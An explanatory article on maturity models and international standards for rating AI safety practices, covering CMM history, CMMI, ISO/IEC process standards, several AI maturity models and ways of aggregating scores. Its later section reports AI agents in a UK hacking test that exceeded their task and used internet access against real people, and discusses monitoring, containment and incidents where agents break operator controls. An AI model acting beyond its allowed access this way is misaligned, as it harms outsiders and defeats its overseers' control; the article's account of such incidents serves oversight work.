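# AI safety maturity models and international standards for evaluating AI safety

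## What are maturity models and AI safety evaluation standards?

A maturity model rates how developed an organisation's practices are, on a series of defined levels. An AI safety evaluation standard is an agreed document on how to test AI systems themselves and report the results. Governments, customers and outside assessors can use both to judge whether organisations that build or use AI keep its risks under control. There are several competing maturity models for AI safety, and none has gained international adoption. Their use of levels goes back to a 1980s scheme that the US military wanted for choosing its software suppliers.

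### The Capability Maturity Model

By the mid-1980s, software was increasingly important to the US Department of Defense's purchases, and the armed services wanted a better way to tell which contractors could deliver it. The Air Force turned to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) set out a list of yes-or-no questions and a procedure for checking the answers. A trained team visited each contractor, normally for at least three working days, and asked for evidence to support the "yes" answers that decided the score. To reach level 2, a contractor had to answer "yes" to at least 80% of the level 2 questions and at least 90% of a starred subset. Each higher level added questions to the earlier ones and kept the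 same cut-offs. According to a footnote, the percentages are arbitrary and serve only to keep assessments consistent.

The method was based on the premise that the quality of a software product depends largely on the quality of the process behind it, and later maturity models have kept that premise. An assessor therefore looks at how people work and infers what they are likely to produce.

The idea of stages was older. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, trace it to Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*, which described five stages in how companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM adapted Crosby's grid to software under Watts Humphrey, who took it to the SEI in 1986 and added the maturity levels. The SEI published the full Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in 1991, partly because too many users had mistaken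 the questionnaire for the model. Version 1.1, from 1993, has these five levels:

1. Initial. The organisation improvises. In a crisis staff drop the plan and go back to coding and testing, and a project succeeds only if it has an exceptional manager and a seasoned team. Level 1 organisations often do deliver products that work, though late and over budget.
2. Repeatable. Managers track cost, schedule and functionality, and they base new plans on what similar projects took. Two projects in the same organisation may still work in quite different ways.
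3. Defined. The organisation writes down one standard process for both engineering and management and trains its staff in it. Each project then adapts that process to its own needs. Peer review of colleagues' work becomes a requirement at this level.
4. Managed. The organisation sets numerical quality goals and measures its processes and products against them. It can tell a real change from random variation, and so it can predict results within known limits.
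5. Optimizing. Staff use the measurements to change the process itself. They trace defects to their causes, remove those causes, and pilot new technology before spreading it.

Paulk and colleagues describe the levels as an ordinal scale, which ranks them without measuring the distances between them, so level 4 is higher than level 2 but not twice as good. Moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years, and each later step usually took about two years. The 1987 method averaged the levels of a contractor's projects to rate the whole firm, although averaging is not strictly valid on an ordinal scale.

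The order matters because each level supports the next. A level 1 organisation can benefit from peer review, a level 3 practice, but it will tend to abandon the reviews when a deadline threatens. An organisation that collects measurements before it has a common process gets numbers that are hard to compare between projects. In 1993 the SEI knew of few organisations at levels 4 and 5, so it defined those levels by analogy with other industries and from a handful of software examples. Anyone who writes a maturity model for AI safety faces the same difficulty, because few organisations have done AI safety work for long.

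A higher maturity level was supposed to mean better results for a buyer on time, cost and quality. Suppose an organisation plans to deliver ten similar projects on 1 May. According to Paulk and colleagues, as the organisation matures, the average delivery date moves closer to 1 May, the dates vary less, and the organisation can set an earlier target. They caution that unprecedented systems make results more variable, even in a mature organisation. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, routinely build such systems.

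### CMMI and the ISO/IEC series

The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) covered systems engineering as well as software, and CMMI has since become a general model of how organisations work. According to CMMI Institute's *About ISACA*, Carnegie Mellon founded the institute in 2012 to take the model beyond software, and ISACA, a non-profit association for technology professionals, acquired it in 2016. The institute counts more than 10,000 user organisations in 106 countries. ISACA announced a later update that added data management, people management and virtual work.

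CMMI now has two scales. In CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance*, maturity levels from 0 to 5 describe a whole organisation, while capability levels from 0 to 3 describe its work in one practice area. An organisation can therefore have a single maturity level but different capability levels across practice areas.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) developed a parallel series of standards, first under the number 15504 and since 2015 under numbers from 33001 upwards. ISS, the Serbian standards body, lists ISO/IEC 33001 as confirmed on 8 January 2026, so it is still current. ISO/IEC 33001 defines a maturity model as one that identifies which sets of processes belong to which level of a maturity scale (ISO/IEC, 2015). A companion document, ISO/IEC 33020, provides a six-point scale for rating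 a single process. It warns that a rating shows that an organisation can perform a process at a given level but does not guarantee that it will (ISO/IEC, 2019). This limit applies to every scheme of this type.

| Level | CMM (1993), whole organisation | CMMI (current), whole organisation | ISO/IEC 33020 (2019), single process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no such level | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| 1 | Initial | Initial | Performed |
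| 2 | Repeatable | Managed | Managed |
| 3 | Defined | Defined | Established |
| 4 | Managed | Quantitatively Managed | Predictable |
| 5 | Optimizing | Optimizing | Innovating |

The same level name can mean different things in different versions of a maturity model. In the 1993 Capability Maturity Model, "Managed" was one level below the top and meant control by measurement. In current CMMI, it is level 2 and means that individual projects have plans and controls.

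Several bodies have now applied maturity models to AI. ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model* announces an extension of CMMI that adds AI-related content to all 31 practice areas, for enterprises that adopt AI or supply it to customers. The US General Services Administration's (GSA) *AI Guide for Government* contains an AI Capability Maturity Model meant to mark milestones in federal agencies' adoption of AI. The AI Security Maturity Model applies maturity levels to security. The GSA model rates agencies that use AI, so a high rating is not evidence about the companies that build the most capable models.

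### Three kinds of standard

Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". This is narrower than the everyday use of "standard" for any respected document. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes such standards from the voluntary guidelines that NIST and other agencies write for companies. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework is therefore guidance, regardless of how many companies follow it.

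Some standards set requirements for how an organisation manages its work. *Types of standards*, from Croatia's standards body, HZN, uses the general term "process standard" for a document that sets requirements a process must fulfil. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems. NIST describes it as part of a group that people sometimes view as the flagship of ISO and IEC's work on AI. A company conforms by running an orderly system for managing its AI, whatever its models can do. Maturity models are similar, but they grade a company instead of only determining whether it conforms.

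A test-method standard specifies how to carry out a test. Electropedia's definition of *testing standard* (2013) includes matters such as sampling, statistical methods and the sequence of tests. For AI, NIST lists the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing, with two parts on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and ISO/IEC 4213, on performance metrics for tasks such as classification. Two laboratories that follow the same method should get comparable results, but the method does not determine whether those results are good enough.

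Pass marks come from what HZN would class as product standards, which state the requirements a product must meet to be fit for its purpose. A standard for cycle helmets, for instance, can describe a drop test and limit the shock that may reach the head. An equivalent for AI safety might limit how often a model may give dangerous instructions under a specified attack. That limit would be of little use without an agreed test method, because a developer could meet it by testing its own model with weak attacks.

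That dependence is a problem at present because little of the standards work deals with measurement. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) cites an earlier NIST finding that relatively few projects in the main ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI have focused on measurement. NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the topics that are urgent and ready for standardisation, and lists test datasets and conformity assessment (checking that an organisation or product meets a standard's requirements) among those that need more scientific work first.

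### Laws, company policies and benchmarks

HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* groups standards, codes of practice and regulations together as "normative documents". They can look alike, but a law binds everyone it covers, while a standard is voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding. In the 1980s, for example, the Pentagon bought software under contracts that invoked a military standard, DoD-STD-2167A. What a law compels by making a standard binding depends on the kind of standard. A management-process standard requires orderly work and a test-method standard requires a particular test, but neither requires a particular result unless a pass mark is set.

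A company policy doesn't need consensus or outside approval. The main example in AI is the frontier safety framework, a frontier developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. A framework can combine management procedures, test methods and pass marks, but the company can change it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can publish one, and running it produces a score. A test-method standard could govern how a laboratory runs the benchmark, including elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A pass-mark standard could set the minimum acceptable score. A management-process standard would only require a company to choose suitable tests, run them and act on the results.

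### Four things that have levels

AI safety schemes use the word "level" for four different things. Maturity models grade an organisation's practices. Frontier developers grade their models' dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. These developers set capability thresholds at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. Safeguards can also have levels, based on how well they resist theft of the model or misuse by its users. Schemes such as the AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an assessment deserves, based on its depth and the assessor's access and independence.

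An invented developer, Larchfield, shows how far the four can come apart.

| What has the level | Larchfield's level | Reason | Is a high level good news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices | High | Trained staff follow a written test plan before every release and record every incident | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | High | The newest model gives expert-level help with a step in making a pathogen | No |
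| Strength of safeguards | Low | A patient user can get past the filters in an afternoon | Yes |
| Confidence in the assessment | Low | The assessor had two days, used only the public product and saw no internal records | Yes |

Larchfield could truthfully advertise a high maturity level. A small firm with one weak AI model and no written procedures would be rated at the lowest level of the same maturity model, though it might well be less dangerous than Larchfield.

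The word "capability" adds to the confusion. In the CMM, process capability is the range of results an organisation can expect from following its process, and in ISO/IEC 33020 it is the ability of a process to meet business goals. More capability is reassuring in both of these senses, but in a frontier safety framework the word means the power of the model, and a higher level is a reason for alarm. To keep the meanings apart, it helps to use *safety capability* for an organisation's ability to find, reduce and respond to the risks of its AI systems, and *dangerous capability* for what a model can do.

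### Comparing developers, countries and years

Two developers' ratings are comparable only if they use the same scale and scope and the assessors interpret the questions alike. To keep interpretation consistent, Humphrey and colleagues sent a single team to every contractor competing for the same contract. ISO/IEC call the factors that affect comparability the "process context" and expect assessors to document them. Frontier developers each write their own framework and choose their own thresholds, so even the scale differs.

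Even when countries share a standard, each government decides whether to make it binding and whether to accept a foreign assessor's findings. Governments have commercial interests in these decisions because, as Lane points out, they can use technical standards as barriers to trade.

Even for a single organisation, maturity ratings from different years can be hard to compare. A move from level 2 to level 3 means little if the requirements for level 3 have changed in the meantime. Humphrey and colleagues expected such changes, writing in 1987 that advancing practice would call for additional criteria and higher expectations. In AI, the models that an organisation has to control change too, so a developer's maturity rating may rise in a year when its models' dangerous capabilities grow faster than its safeguards.

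## What do maturity models for AI safety measure?

Most published maturity models for AI rate companies that use AI or build ordinary products with it, and none of the seven main models targets frontier developers. An assessor, or the company itself, checks for policies, trained staff and regular tests. The seven models differ on what counts as maturity. In some it means adopting AI successfully, in others it means managing AI's risks, and in one Chinese standard it mostly means that the AI works well.

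### Adopting AI and managing its risks

A high AI maturity rating can mean only that an organisation uses AI well. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this type from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The model has 20 dimensions in six groups, and an organisation rates itself by answering one multiple-choice question for each dimension. Some dimensions bear on safety, such as test and evaluation, or security and privacy. On others, an organisation scores higher for having an AI strategy, forming partnerships or using AI widely, and the aim is for staff at every level to embrace AI. A level 1 organisation has no AI champion, and by level 3 it has a formal company-wide training programme. A hospital that kept AI out of diagnosis as a precaution could score lower on usage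 and adoption.

In *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues built an early maturity model that rates risk management. They turned the recommendations in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into 60 statements under nine topics. An assessor can score every statement or, for a quicker result, only the topics. Each statement describes something the company does, such as regularly evaluating and documenting bias. The model leaves out general claims such as "Our AI systems are fair" because an assessor can't verify them in the same way.

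The assessor scores each statement from 1 to 5, using three criteria:

- Coverage: how much of the relevant NIST guidance the activity takes in.
- Robustness: whether trained people with enough time and money do the work regularly, across the company, and adapt it when products change.
- Input diversity: how many kinds of people inside and outside the company contribute.

A score of 5 requires a high mark on all three. The assessor must also cite evidence, such as company documents or first-hand knowledge, and distinguish a lack of evidence that the company does something from evidence that it doesn't.

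The pattern of scores can be more useful than the average. NIST's framework has four functions: mapping risks, measuring them, managing them and governing the whole effort. A company that scores well on governance and badly on the rest may have policies that its staff mostly ignore, which Dotan and colleagues call ethics washing. One that scores well on governance and management but badly on mapping and measurement may be managing risks it doesn't understand.

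Dotan and colleagues also objected that earlier models assumed a single route to maturity. Microsoft's model, for instance, put support from senior management at the last stage. That may suit a large corporation, but in a small firm the founder often starts the work. One start-up told them it feared a low rating because it had no written company-wide policy, even though its staff already did what such a policy would require. Their model has no fixed order, so a company can begin with either the policies or the work.

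A maturity rating also depends on who answers the questions. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) applied a five-level model to 1,000 organisations through a survey of senior executives. The executives first picked the risks they considered relevant to their company, such as privacy or reliability. The researchers then asked only about measures against those risks. These answers determined half of the rating, and on that half a company lost no points for an unmanaged risk that its executive had overlooked.

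### Security and management models

The newer models focus more on security. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, adapted its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) from an older model for secure software. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* lists eight domains, each with three levels: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Security Careers Help's *Building Trustworthy AI* adds that each domain has two streams, one for creating and promoting practices and one for measuring and improving them. Companies assess themselves, and Centraleyes' *OWASP AIMA* notes that there is no certification. An AIMA level in a company's marketing is therefore the company's own opinion unless it also publishes the evidence.

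The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, wrote its AI Security Maturity Model for security leaders whose colleagues are adopting AI faster than rules for it can be written. (The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* describes a separate model with the same name, also for enterprises that use AI.) The SANS model has three pillars (protecting, using and governing AI) and five stages. For each stage, it lists indicators for the security programme and its people, metrics, and the steps to the next stage. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. Its "Principle of Least Agency" takes the long-standing security rule that each user should have only the access they need and extends it to agents.

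The right stage for a company depends on its industry, the regulations it faces and how it uses AI, so SANS does not expect every company to aim for the highest stage. SANS considers a 30-person company with proof of stage 2 more secure than a large enterprise that claims stage 3 without documents.

CMMI AIM, which CMMI Institute launched in July 2026, adds outside assessment. Salivio (2026) reports in *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams* that nearly half of CMMI's 31 practice areas contain additions specific to AI. Companies can view their results by eight domains: data, development, people, safety, security, services, suppliers and virtual collaboration. The safety domain concerns the safe use of AI.

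CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* describes a model for organisations that use, develop, buy or integrate AI. A frontier developer could therefore, in principle, request an appraisal. The institute promotes the model as a way to grow the business and gain a competitive advantage, as well as to manage AI risk, so a company's rating reflects much besides safety.

### Two Chinese schemes

The China Electronics Standardization Association's *Information technology* (2019), better known as T/CESA 1041, rates the AI services that cloud providers sell. Huawei and Xiaomi helped draft it. Half of the score comes from infrastructure, including storage, computing power and security, and half from what the AI can do, such as recognising speech or holding a conversation. A provider gets full marks for speech recognition if its system recognises more than 90% of speech under varying noise and makes few false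 detections.

Safety makes up a small share of this score. The standard includes sample weights for three settings. Security and privacy together account for 12.5% of the total for smart home devices and industrial equipment maintenance, and 15% for medical diagnosis. Other items, such as resistance to manipulated data, are also relevant to safety.

Suppose a provider is scored with the home-device weights and earns 5 on everything except security and privacy, where it earns 1, the lowest mark, on every item. Its score is 0.875 × 5 + 0.125 × 1 = 4.5, exactly enough for the top level. A mark of 1 on those items means, among other things, that few connections are safe from eavesdropping and that developers or database administrators can get around the encryption on sensitive data.

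The second scheme rates firms that sell AI-security services, such as protecting a customer's models and data. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a state body, sets out the entry level in its guide for applicants, *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南（人工智能安全类一级）* (2026). The scheme's five levels run from basic execution to continuous improvement, much like those of the Capability Maturity Model.

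Even at level 1, the applicant must employ at least four full-time registered information security professionals, and no client may have refused to sign off one of its AI-security projects in the past two years. The applicant must also be able to carry out 12 AI-security processes, which cover models, data, applications and the environment in which the AI runs. Examples include assessing the security of a training environment, isolating a running system and controlling the content that a model generates. Six more processes concern project management, such as quality assurance and coordination with suppliers.

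CNITSEC's assessors read the firm's records, interview its staff and watch them demonstrate their tools. A panel of experts then reviews the evidence. This is stricter than a self-assessment, but the certificate covers only the firm that provides the protection, so a developer doesn't acquire a safety rating by hiring a certified firm.

| Model | Who or what it rates | What it covers | Evidence | Main purpose |
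|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE AI Maturity Model (2023) | Organisations adopting AI | 20 dimensions, from ethics to usage | The organisation's answers to 20 multiple-choice questions | Plan successful adoption |
| NIST-based model (2024) | Organisations that develop or manage AI systems | 60 statements on risk management | Documents and first-hand knowledge | Find gaps in risk management |
| OWASP AIMA (2025) | Organisations that build or use AI systems | Eight domains, from responsible AI to operations | Self-assessment | Improve security and responsible use |
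| SANS AI Security Maturity Model (May 2026) | Companies adopting AI | Protecting, using and governing AI | Documents, metrics, and indicators for programme and staff | Show security leaders what to do next |
| CMMI AIM (July 2026) | Organisations that use, develop, buy or integrate AI | 31 practice areas, also grouped into eight domains | Independent appraisal | Improve performance and demonstrate governance |
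| T/CESA 1041 (2019) | Cloud providers' AI services | Infrastructure, security and the quality of AI functions | Technical features and measured performance | Grade AI services |
| CNITSEC qualification (June 2026) | Firms that sell AI-security services | At level 1, 12 AI-security and six project processes | Documents, interviews and demonstrations | Help customers choose a provider |

### Who writes the models

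Private companies, especially technology and consulting firms, wrote most of the early maturity models for AI ethics. Dotan and colleagues saw a conflict of interest in this, because large technology companies were also lobbying regulators over what good AI governance should mean.

Many of the models now online come from vendors of security tools or consulting services, and they publish no validation. Buyers therefore have no evidence that two assessors would agree on a rating, or that companies with higher ratings have fewer incidents. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared* (2026) separates five independent models from those of "tool vendors with a product to attach", although Cycode is also a vendor. Its list includes the OWASP and SANS models and an AI Adoption Maturity Model released in June 2026 by Accenture and the Software Engineering Institute, which created the original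 Capability Maturity Model.

Independent authors have not solved the validation problem either. Dotan and colleagues tried their model on a convenience sample of start-up leaders, investors and ethics experts, and expected scores to vary widely between assessors. CMMI AIM had more outside input, with about 100 companies commenting on drafts and a pilot programme that evaluated IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation. But IBM Consulting also sponsored the group that wrote the AI content, so its pilot appraisal is weak evidence that the model works for others.

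### Why rate practices instead of harm?

People most want to know whether an AI company's systems will cause severe harm. Such harms are rare, so a clean record gives little information. A developer with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe each year has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and its record would then look the same as that of a developer with almost no risk. To show with 95% confidence that its yearly risk is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe. Its risk would also have to stay constant throughout, but developers replace their models every few months.

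Common failures are much easier to count than rare catastrophes. T/CESA 1041 can rate speech recognition by its results because a provider can test thousands of recordings in a day. An assessor of catastrophic risk has no comparable test, so they look at precautions such as test plans, staff training and incident drills.

Dotan and colleagues also chose to rate practices because concepts such as fairness mean different things in different settings, and they wanted companies to choose their own measures. They accept that a company can therefore earn a high score while its AI does real harm. Once a score becomes a target, companies will look for easy ways to raise it. Dotan and colleagues add that companies can also game direct measures of harm.

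Such ratings still rely on the premise of the 1987 method, that a better process gives a better result. Near misses could help test this premise for AI safety, because they happen more often than disasters.

### What the models leave out for frontier developers

In 2026 several organisations reported that AI agents had taken unintended actions during tests. One was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents went well beyond their task and used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments.

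AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed on 12 October. It describes the practices that the institute thinks frontier developers most urgently need. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several existing risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge while a model is still in development. It hopes that agreed best practice will later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements.

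Maturity models are poorly suited to this kind of risk because they tend to treat monitoring and incident response as work that begins after a product's release. In the NIST-based model, assessors skip statements that do not yet apply to a system's stage of development. Dotan and colleagues say, for example, that plans for monitoring, incident response and recovery become relevant only after deployment. If a developer's unreleased model attacked outsiders during a test, the assessor would not yet have scored the developer's plans for handling it. AIMA also puts incident response under operations, its domain for deployed systems.

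A US list from the same month allows a more detailed comparison. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. AISI names the NIST centre that co-wrote the list as one of its technical partners. The practices cover incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker. Ordinary security models mostly concern attackers, so they give little guidance on incidents that an AI system causes unprompted.

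The existing models do have rough counterparts for several of the ten practices. CNITSEC requires isolation of running systems and emergency response, MITRE has a dimension for monitoring, and SANS covers limits on what agents may do. But none of the seven gives a separate rating for these four:

- validating and securing the monitors themselves
- verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work after an incident
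- notifying the government of an incident
- sharing information about incidents with the public

The longer questionnaires may touch on some of these within a broader question. An assessor could still give a high score for monitoring without learning whether the monitors would catch a capable agent.

Frontier developers also use their newest models internally, often before anyone outside has access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, names three areas as central to the risks of that internal use: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and model alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). SANS's guidance on agents comes close to covering the second area, though SANS wrote it for companies that deploy agents in their business. None of the seven maturity models has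 a dimension for alignment, tests of dangerous capabilities or capability thresholds. Frontier developers cover the tests and thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks.

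## How are the levels built, and how is an organisation scored?

A maturity model divides a subject into areas, describes each area at several levels, and specifies the evidence that separates one level from the next. It may also need a rule for combining the results for each area into an overall rating. Depending on that rule, a company that is strong in three areas and very weak in a fourth can get a good rating or the worst possible rating.

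### Inside the AI Security Maturity Model

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) rates the security programme of a company that uses AI. The alliance, a non-profit industry group, divides such a programme into twelve categories in three domains:

- Foundational: governance, organisation management (the technical enforcement of governance decisions), identity and access management, and security monitoring.
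- Structural: the security of infrastructure, models, applications and data.
- Procedural: risk and provider assessment, AI-supported development and the software supply chain, compliance and audit, and incident response.

The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. They follow the original Capability Maturity Model, with new names for the top two. A company at level 1 has no AI-specific security, so the model has no objectives for that level. Each category has one to three objectives at every level from 2 to 5, for a total of 48 to 144.

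The alliance chose these objectives as indicators that help distinguish companies at one level from those at the next, and some would make poor goals. For example, one level 2 indicator is reconciling three sources of information by hand. A company that does this can repeat the work but has not yet defined a standard way to do it. The alliance keeps such indicators out of its AI Controls Matrix, a full catalogue of recommended safeguards. A company that meets an indicator is probably at or near that level, but it may still lack other safeguards that are usual there.

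A companion document explains why each indicator points to its level and what evidence an assessor should look at, including logs, system settings, registry entries, training records and written decisions. Software can check some indicators, but most of those on governance and process need a person. Labels show which types of AI deployment each indicator applies to, so a company that only buys AI as an online service can skip the ones about running its own models.

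The alliance suggests starting with a 30-minute self-assessment. The company then sets a target for each category and uses the indicators to find what is missing. It may replace an indicator with its own if the substitute represents the same level. This makes the model easier to adapt, but two companies at level 3 may have met different requirements.

The alliance advises most companies not to aim for level 5 in most categories. The step up from level 4 is often steep, and for many uses of AI the extra reduction in risk doesn't justify the cost. It considers levels 3 to 4 a reasonable target for many enterprises in the foundational and structural categories, with levels 4 to 5 only where their use of AI makes a category especially important. A small company, or one that has just started using AI, might aim for levels 2 to 3.

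The overall structure received more than 600 public comments, but the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledged at the launch that the individual objectives had not yet gone through public review. Their levels are therefore based on the judgement of the experts who drafted them. No published data show that companies meeting a level 4 objective are more mature than those meeting only level 3 objectives.

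### One category from level 2 to level 5

The alliance copied the AISMM's structure from an older cloud computing model that it developed with the research firms IANS and Securosis. IANS's *Cloud Security Maturity Model* (2024) describes every category at every level in a single grid, and its row on incident response shows how such a category progresses from level to level. The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026), which belongs to SANS's separate AI Security Maturity Model, has a similar progression for incidents involving AI.

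| Level | Cloud incident response (the AISMM's predecessor) | AI incident response (SANS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff use existing playbooks, if there are any | No AI-specific response, and unclear ownership |
| 2 | Staff respond by hand, with inconsistent data collection and escalation | The general incident process covers AI, with no AI-specific procedures |
| 3 | Staff respond by hand but consistently, with basic tools | AI-specific procedures, logs that follow an agent through each step, and a clear split between security and reliability problems |
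| 4 | Trained responders have cloud-specific tools and automate some steps, such as quarantining a machine | Records of the agent's reasoning and decisions, and tracking of the time taken to detect and respond to incidents |
| 5 | A dedicated team runs a fully automated workflow and tests it with simulated incidents | Lessons from past incidents continuously improve the defences |

The AISMM's incident response category covers playbooks for events such as a compromised agent, model abuse, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

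In the cloud model, level 3 differs from level 2 mostly in consistency, and levels 4 and 5 depend heavily on automation. In the SANS model, a company needs procedures, logs and clear ownership to reach level 3, so one that has written procedures but can't trace what its agents did falls between levels 2 and 3. Neither model sets a maximum time for containing an incident. A SANS score of 4 shows that a company tracks its response times, but those times could still be long.

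### One level for everything, or one for each area

In a staged model, an organisation reaches a level by meeting the requirements for that level and all the levels below it. CMMI's maturity levels work this way. Other models, such as the AISMM, give each area its own series of steps. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) calls this type a focus-area model.

With staged levels, a buyer or regulator gets one result that is easy to state, and an organisation can see what to do next. But one missing practice can keep a whole organisation at a lower level. A pass mark below 100%, as in the 1987 method for software contractors, reduces this problem. A staged model also sets the same order of improvement for everyone, and Dotan and colleagues objected to this on behalf of start-ups.

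Giving each area its own level avoids that assumption and shows where the weaknesses are. The areas still depend on each other. In the AISMM, some level 4 objectives are written for companies that have already reached level 3 in another category. The alliance treats these dependencies as guidance, so a company can claim the higher level without meeting them.

### Partly meeting a requirement

Organisations often meet a requirement only in part. ISO/IEC 33020, the standard for rating a single process, deals with this by dividing each level into "process attributes". One of the attributes at level 2, for instance, concerns how well the organisation plans and tracks the work. The assessor judges how far the process achieves each attribute, using four steps:

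| Rating | Share of the attribute achieved |
|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0 to 15% |
| Partially achieved | More than 15%, up to 50% |
| Largely achieved | More than 50%, up to 85% |
| Fully achieved | More than 85% |

To reach a level, a process must at least largely achieve the attributes of that level and fully achieve those of every level below. Suppose a company's process for testing AI models fully achieves level 1 and largely achieves levels 2 and 3. The process is at level 2, and it can't reach level 3 until it fully achieves level 2.

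The percentages usually express an assessor's judgement of the evidence, so they are less exact than they look. Two assessors who put the same attribute at 84% and 86% would give it different ratings, even though a single rating covers everything from 51% to 85%. The ISO/IEC standard also offers three rating methods and several ways to aggregate ratings, so assessors who want comparable results have to agree on which to use.

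### Average, minimum or gate

Suppose an assessor rates two companies from 1 to 5 in each of four areas, and they must reach at least level 2 in incident response. This is a gate, a minimum requirement in one area that high scores elsewhere can't offset.

| | Governance | Testing | Monitoring | Incident response | Average | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 | Fails |
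| Company B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | Passes |

Company A is ahead on the average and behind on the other two measures. Its average of 3.25 does not show that it is unprepared for an incident. The average also gives the company little reason to fix the problem, because moving incident response from 1 to 2 would raise the average to 3.5, the same as moving governance from 4 to 5.

A more basic problem, which already affected the 1987 method, is that an average assumes equal steps between levels, but the levels only rank organisations. ISO/IEC 33003, a companion standard, describes the capability levels of ISO/IEC 33020 as ordinal (ISO/IEC, 2015). The Cloud Security Alliance's warning about the steep climb to level 5 also suggests unequal steps.

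The size of the steps between levels can determine which company scores higher. Suppose the early steps bring most of the protection, so that levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 0, 6, 9 and 10 points. Company A then averages (10 + 10 + 10 + 0) ÷ 4 = 7.5 points and Company B averages 9, so B is now ahead, even though the ratings and the order of the levels haven't changed. Company A's lead in the table depended on an untested assumption about the spacing between levels.

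The minimum doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the levels. Company B's lowest area is above Company A's, whatever the levels are worth. For example, the ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist for machine-learning systems, takes the lowest of four section scores so that a team can't neglect any section, as Naik and colleagues note.

But the minimum doesn't reflect progress outside the weakest area. A company rated 1 in all four areas has the same minimum as Company A, which may have spent years improving three of them. The minimum also tends to fall as a model adds areas, since each is another chance to get a low rating, so the lowest of twelve ratings is hard to compare with the lowest of four.

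A gate sets a minimum for the areas that matter most and leaves the rest to an average or a profile. It suits incident response, because good governance doesn't contain an incident that is already under way. Choosing which areas get a gate and how high to set it is difficult. If the gate in the example applied only to governance, Company A would pass.

SANS combines these approaches. Its tool asks 15 questions, five for each of its three pillars: Protect, Utilize and Govern. It weights the pillars according to the company's industry and then applies two caps:

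- The overall stage can't be more than one above the Govern stage.
- The overall stage can't be more than one above the lowest pillar.

A company at stage 5 on both Protect and Utilize and stage 2 on Govern would average 4 with equal weights, but the caps lower its score to 3. Since Govern is one of the three pillars, the second cap covers every case the first does.

The caps work between pillars, so they can miss a weakness inside a pillar. Incident response is one of the five questions under Govern. If the pillar score is a simple average, a company that scores 4 on the other four questions and 0 on incident response gets 3.2 for Govern. If it also scores 4 on the other two pillars, neither cap would lower its result.

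### Grading the evidence

All these calculations depend on the ratings entered. SANS tells companies to rate themselves no higher than 2 on anything they can't support with a document, policy or metric, but in a self-assessment nobody checks that they do.

AgentStripes, released in October 2026 by Naik and colleagues at the Indian company Algen.AI, makes the strength of the evidence part of the score. It applies a maturity model to a product, one released version of an AI agent, and gives it a level from 0 to 7 "stripes". The assessment covers 40 properties in 12 areas. Two of these are that an agent can't keep running without limit, and that actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval or have some other constraint. Naik and colleagues call these properties capabilities, but most are safeguards or good engineering.

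Each property gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). It also gets a separate grade for the evidence behind that rating, and each grade carries a credit:

| Grade | Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The assessor could not assess the property | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own test runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 |
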